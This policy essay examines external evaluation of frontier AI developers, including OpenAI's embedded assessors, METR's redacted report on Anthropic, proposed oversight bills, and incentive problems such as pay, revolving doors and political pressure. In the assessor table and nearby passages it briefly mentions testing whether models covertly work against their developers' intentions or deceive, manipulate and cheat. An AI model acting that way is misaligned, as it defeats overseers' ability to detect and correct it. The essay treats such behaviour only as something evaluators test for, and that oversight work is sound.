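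OpenAI's version is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send assessors. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships.

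The terms collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) show that the four assessors have quite different jobs. So do the announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
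| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with one report |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible when visitors will see trade secrets, but a bank that could turn away examiners could easily avoid the toughest ones. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, while the AEF-1 checklist covers only simultaneous employment.

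Someone who leaves after six weeks has less time to grow attached to the company, though one New York Fed employee told David Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks. But a short contract has to be renewed. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not finalised the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second.

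Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. An unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. If that is right, the restriction on publishing is a serious one.

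The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, comes closest to bank supervision. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but does not mention evaluators' pay or later jobs.

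Pay would be a problem for evaluators on the ordinary federal scale. CAISI's advertised maximum for a research scientist is $195,200. Congress could exempt the evaluators from the scale, as it exempted the bank regulators in 1989. But even the OCC's cap of $319,800 is less than the roughly $390,000 that AI companies often pay a new PhD. The same exemption would therefore help much less than it did at the OCC, where an ordinary examiner's pay is competitive with pay in bank compliance.

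The existing federal rules on jobs after government service would not have much effect either. They bar senior employees from contacting their old agency for a year, which matters to lawyers and lobbyists because their work can depend on that contact. A developer that hired a government evaluator would mostly want technical skill, which the evaluator could use without contacting former colleagues. The rule would therefore deter few people from becoming evaluators, but it would also do little to discourage them from being lenient toward a possible future employer.

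### What Anthropic redacted from METR's report

The first major result of METR's access was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new models. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

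METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main measure, Anthropic's own version of a published index of model capabilities, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4 times. The estimate depended partly on whose measure the evaluator used, as it does with banks' risk models.

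Access to private documents evidently helped. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. A confidential version of that report was less certain, calling a figure above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have made this comparison.

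METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because training details are valuable to rivals. But readers can't tell whether the evidence supports the conclusions, or whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

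Paying METR's researchers more, or hiring better ones, would not have changed Anthropic's right to redact their work. At the midpoint of METR's March salary range, the staff time for the assessment cost about $210,000, so doubling those salaries would have cost another $210,000.

The formal right to veto a report is also a poor guide to what gets published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three had seen only the company's internal risk report. Under still earlier terms, for an unpaid evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary (METR, 2026). The new terms gave METR more independence and much more access, so it had more secrets that Anthropic wanted to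 protect.

Bank supervisors also keep nearly all their evidence secret, but in banking a public agency sees everything and can act on it. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could do the same without publishing trade secrets, although the public would then have to trust the government instead of METR.

### Private auditors and the companies that hire them

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards but, like the other two bills, would let the government block dangerous models.

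Some requirements already exist. Illinois passed an audit requirement in July, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as the states that have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning what auditing involves.

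Private auditors can pay their staff more than the federal pay cap allows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already pays more than any of the bank regulators offers an examiner. But private auditors usually need clients, and an auditor paid by the firm it reviews has a reason to be lenient. Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave inflated ratings to many securities whose issuers were paying them.

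In October, Anthropic pitched lawmakers a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided that payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

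Paying an evaluator the same amount whatever it finds prevents the most direct bias, but the evaluator still has a financial reason to avoid criticism that could jeopardise its next contract. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year on these terms. If a critical report lowers the chance of renewal from 90 to 60 percent, publishing it reduces the evaluator's expected income next year by $600,000. Raising staff pay would not remove this loss, because it falls on the organisation, and might make the organisation more dependent on the contract.

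The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to companies. An auditor could then criticise a developer without losing the next assignment. The rotation between state and federal bank examiners works similarly.

The history of financial supervision suggests two possible problems with the clearinghouse's funding. First, the fees are opt-in, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditors might stop paying. The SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks was weak partly because the firms could leave. Second, the clearinghouse would depend on very few developers. If five shared the cost equally, each would provide 20 percent of its income, whereas the OTS received at most 15 percent of its income from Washington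 Mutual. A compulsory fee would solve the first problem but not the second, unless the government guaranteed the budget when a developer's payments fell.

The other doubt is whether there are enough qualified auditors for neutral assignment to work. If only two organisations in the country can assess how a model behaves during training, and one has recently employed people from the developer, the clearinghouse has only one auditor to assign. Assignment also wouldn't stop individual auditors from hoping for a job at the developer they are examining.

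### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Nobody had settled how to fund the regulator or what it would test. The three bills now before Congress would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department instead.

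Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that was more specific about funding. Models would be reviewed by a board of independent technical experts inside a standards body that the federal government oversees. The industry would fund the body so that it could pay for talent and computing. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

FINRA shows that an industry-funded overseer can pay well, but not that good pay leads to good oversight. About 3,200 firms fund FINRA, so a body with five large funders, some of which help set the standards, would be easier to influence.

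The companies had just seen the government restrict exports of two Anthropic models at short notice, which led Anthropic to disable the models temporarily. A predictable regulator would benefit the companies even if it were strict, so their support does not prove that the plan is lenient. Still, the administration's version would have given both AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. Wall Street might push for stricter rules, at least on cybersecurity, because banks would suffer from attacks that use AI.

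The SEC would be an odd choice to oversee this body. It has some knowledge of the brokerage business when it oversees FINRA, but here it would have to judge whether experts had tested an AI model properly, and its staff would have even less relevant experience than the teams it sent to examine Madoff's firm. The plan would move the expertise problem to the SEC unless the agency hired its own AI specialists, and it would have to do so on a pay scale meant for lawyers and accountants.

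### A handful of possible employers

Thousands of banks might hire an American bank examiner, but an AI evaluator who wants to work on the most capable models has perhaps five possible employers and may have assessed several of them. If an evaluator has assessed three of the five in the past year, and all five are equally likely to hire the evaluator next, there is a 60 percent chance that the next employer is a company the evaluator recently assessed. By comparison, in Kempf's study of rating analysts, 14 of the 66 who joined a top bank, or 21 percent, had recently rated its securities.

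This makes leniency a greater danger than it was for the average rating analyst, whose best strategy was to be accurate, since any bank could notice. It also increases the drawbacks of the remedy, a ban on joining recently assessed companies. The ban would block three-fifths of the moves in this example, and some good candidates would refuse to become evaluators on those terms.

Publishing reports could reduce the danger that reviewers go easy on a company that might hire them. Jurkovic and colleagues put their names on their review, so any developer can judge their work, whereas a bank examiner's report is private and other banks cannot read it. A company that wants to find flaws in its own models might well hire someone who found them in a rival's. But redactions undo some of this benefit. If Anthropic removes the best evidence from a report, it becomes the only potential employer that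 knows how good the analysis was, and it also has the most to gain from a lenient report.

A developer can also try to buy the whole organisation that assesses it, which rules on individuals' later jobs would not cover. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, which counts in its favour. No bank can buy the OCC, so financial research does not show how the prospect of being bought affects an overseer's work.

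High pay for evaluators is affordable because there are few companies to supervise. Ten evaluators at each of five developers would cost $50 million a year even at $1 million each, while FINRA spent $1,098 million on its staff in 2024. Bond and Glode's case for hiring cheaper, less able staff is less persuasive when the total cost is small and a weak evaluator may understand nothing useful.

### Little power and a sense of mission

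Most AI evaluators cannot fine a company or stop a release, so their leniency is worth less to companies than a financial regulator's. In Brezis and Weiss's model, a firm offers an overpaid job only if lax oversight is worth more to it than the excess pay. Suppose delaying a new AI model would cost a developer $200 million, and a critical report has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a delay. A softer report is then worth $200,000 to the developer, too little to justify paying someone $1 million more than their work is worth. If a new law raises the chance to 20 percent, the softer report is worth $40 million.

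The studies of lenient regulators may therefore overstate the present danger from job offers. They will become more relevant if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act, because either would immediately make an unfavourable finding more damaging to a company, while employment rules and salaries might take years to adjust. Companies can also influence a weak overseer by threatening to withhold access.

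The evaluators' sense of mission works against the effects of the pay gap. In a small sample, Chen and colleagues found that regulators who had given up more pay to join were less likely to leave. Someone who joined an evaluator to prevent a catastrophe is probably harder to sway with money than someone who joined for the training, and METR can recruit people like Benton, whose decision to join could not be explained by a bank regulator's pay scale.

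But a sense of mission may not keep people at an oversight body, because AI developers have safety teams too. An examiner who joins a bank usually knows they are leaving public service, whereas an AI researcher can join a developer believing, perhaps correctly, that this is the best way to make AI safe. Suppose a researcher values the mission at $150,000 a year when working for METR and at $100,000 when working on a developer's safety team. METR will lose the researcher if it pays over $50,000 less than the developer. If the researcher placed no mission value on the developer's job, METR could pay up to $150,000 less.

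People who write AI policy also move between the two sides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement its frontier AI law, credits 18 writers and advisers. By the time it appeared, one had moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. Neither move shows bias in the report, which says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. But researchers who study revolving doors would expect a developer to value people with inside knowledge of the rules.

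### Skills that date quickly and a job without a profession

The FDIC takes three years to train an examiner, and much of what the examiner learns stays useful for decades. An AI evaluator's knowledge goes out of date faster. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that one year now brings about as much progress as two years did at the earlier pace, and a test that was hard for last year's models may be useless for this year's.

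A cooling-off period has a stronger effect when specialist knowledge loses value quickly. If a bank examiner's knowledge loses 10 percent of its value in a year, a one-year ban on joining industry leaves 90 percent of that value. If an AI evaluator's knowledge loses half its value in a year, the same ban leaves only 50 percent. A short ban might therefore be enough to deter an evaluator from doing favours for a future employer. It would also cost honest evaluators more, so they would need higher pay to compensate.

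Evidence about turnover probably applies less well to AI. Departures hurt the SEC because new employees took years to become fully productive. In AI, someone who left a developer last month may know more about current models than an evaluator with five years' experience. An AI evaluation body might therefore benefit from a steady exchange of staff with developers that would damage a bank regulator. But the newest recruits, whose knowledge is the most useful, also have the most recent ties to the companies.

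Experience still gives some advantage, because knowing how a company evades a question, or when to insist on seeing the original data, stays useful for more than a year. The SEC teams that investigated Madoff needed this judgement more than new financial theory, and people who come straight from an AI developer may not have it.

Bank examiners can learn to inspect companies within an established profession, with trainee posts, manuals, grades and colleagues who have seen a bank fail. AI evaluators have little of this. Higher pay can attract people from developers, but it cannot quickly produce staff with experience of inspecting a company. In the short run, large raises might mostly increase the salaries of people already doing the work. The evidence from banking overstates what higher pay could do for AI oversight, because a banking agency could hire graduates and train them on an existing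 programme.

The lack of a profession also weakens the deterrent to misconduct. In Becker and Stigler's formula, dismissal deters people only if their next job pays less. An accountant who falsifies an audit may lose the licence that every accounting employer requires, but an evaluator dismissed for a dishonest report could still write software for a developer. Accreditation could deter dishonesty without raising salaries, although the Federation of American Scientists proposes to accredit auditors mainly to guarantee minimum standards. To work as a deterrent, accreditation would have to apply to individuals as well as firms, and developers would have to refuse to hire people who had lost it.

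### Political control

Government evaluators also answer to politicians. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). The request raised concerns about the centre's independence. Some contact is normal, since the White House sets AI policy and needs to know about dangerous models. But officials could learn which findings would be unwelcome before they finish the tests.

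Higher pay does not protect evaluators from political pressure and could make them more vulnerable to it. If a politician can have an evaluator dismissed for reporting that a favoured company's model is unsafe, the wage premium that Becker and Stigler meant to deter corruption gives the evaluator a reason to keep quiet. An evaluator who earns $400,000 and could get $150,000 elsewhere has more to lose from dismissal than one who could earn the same salary elsewhere.

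Most AI evaluators could match their government pay elsewhere, because AI developers would hire them. This gives the government less hold over them, though it also tempts them to please developers. An evaluator whose specialist skills are useful only in a government centre would be in a weaker position.

Bank regulators face political pressure too, but several of them collect their own income and have had some legal protection from the president. The Federation of American Scientists recommends relying on private auditors under federal oversight, partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Private auditors would be harder for the White House to direct. But a government that accredits auditors and assigns their work could still reward those who do what it wants, so the clearinghouse would need protection from political pressure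 as well as from the companies.
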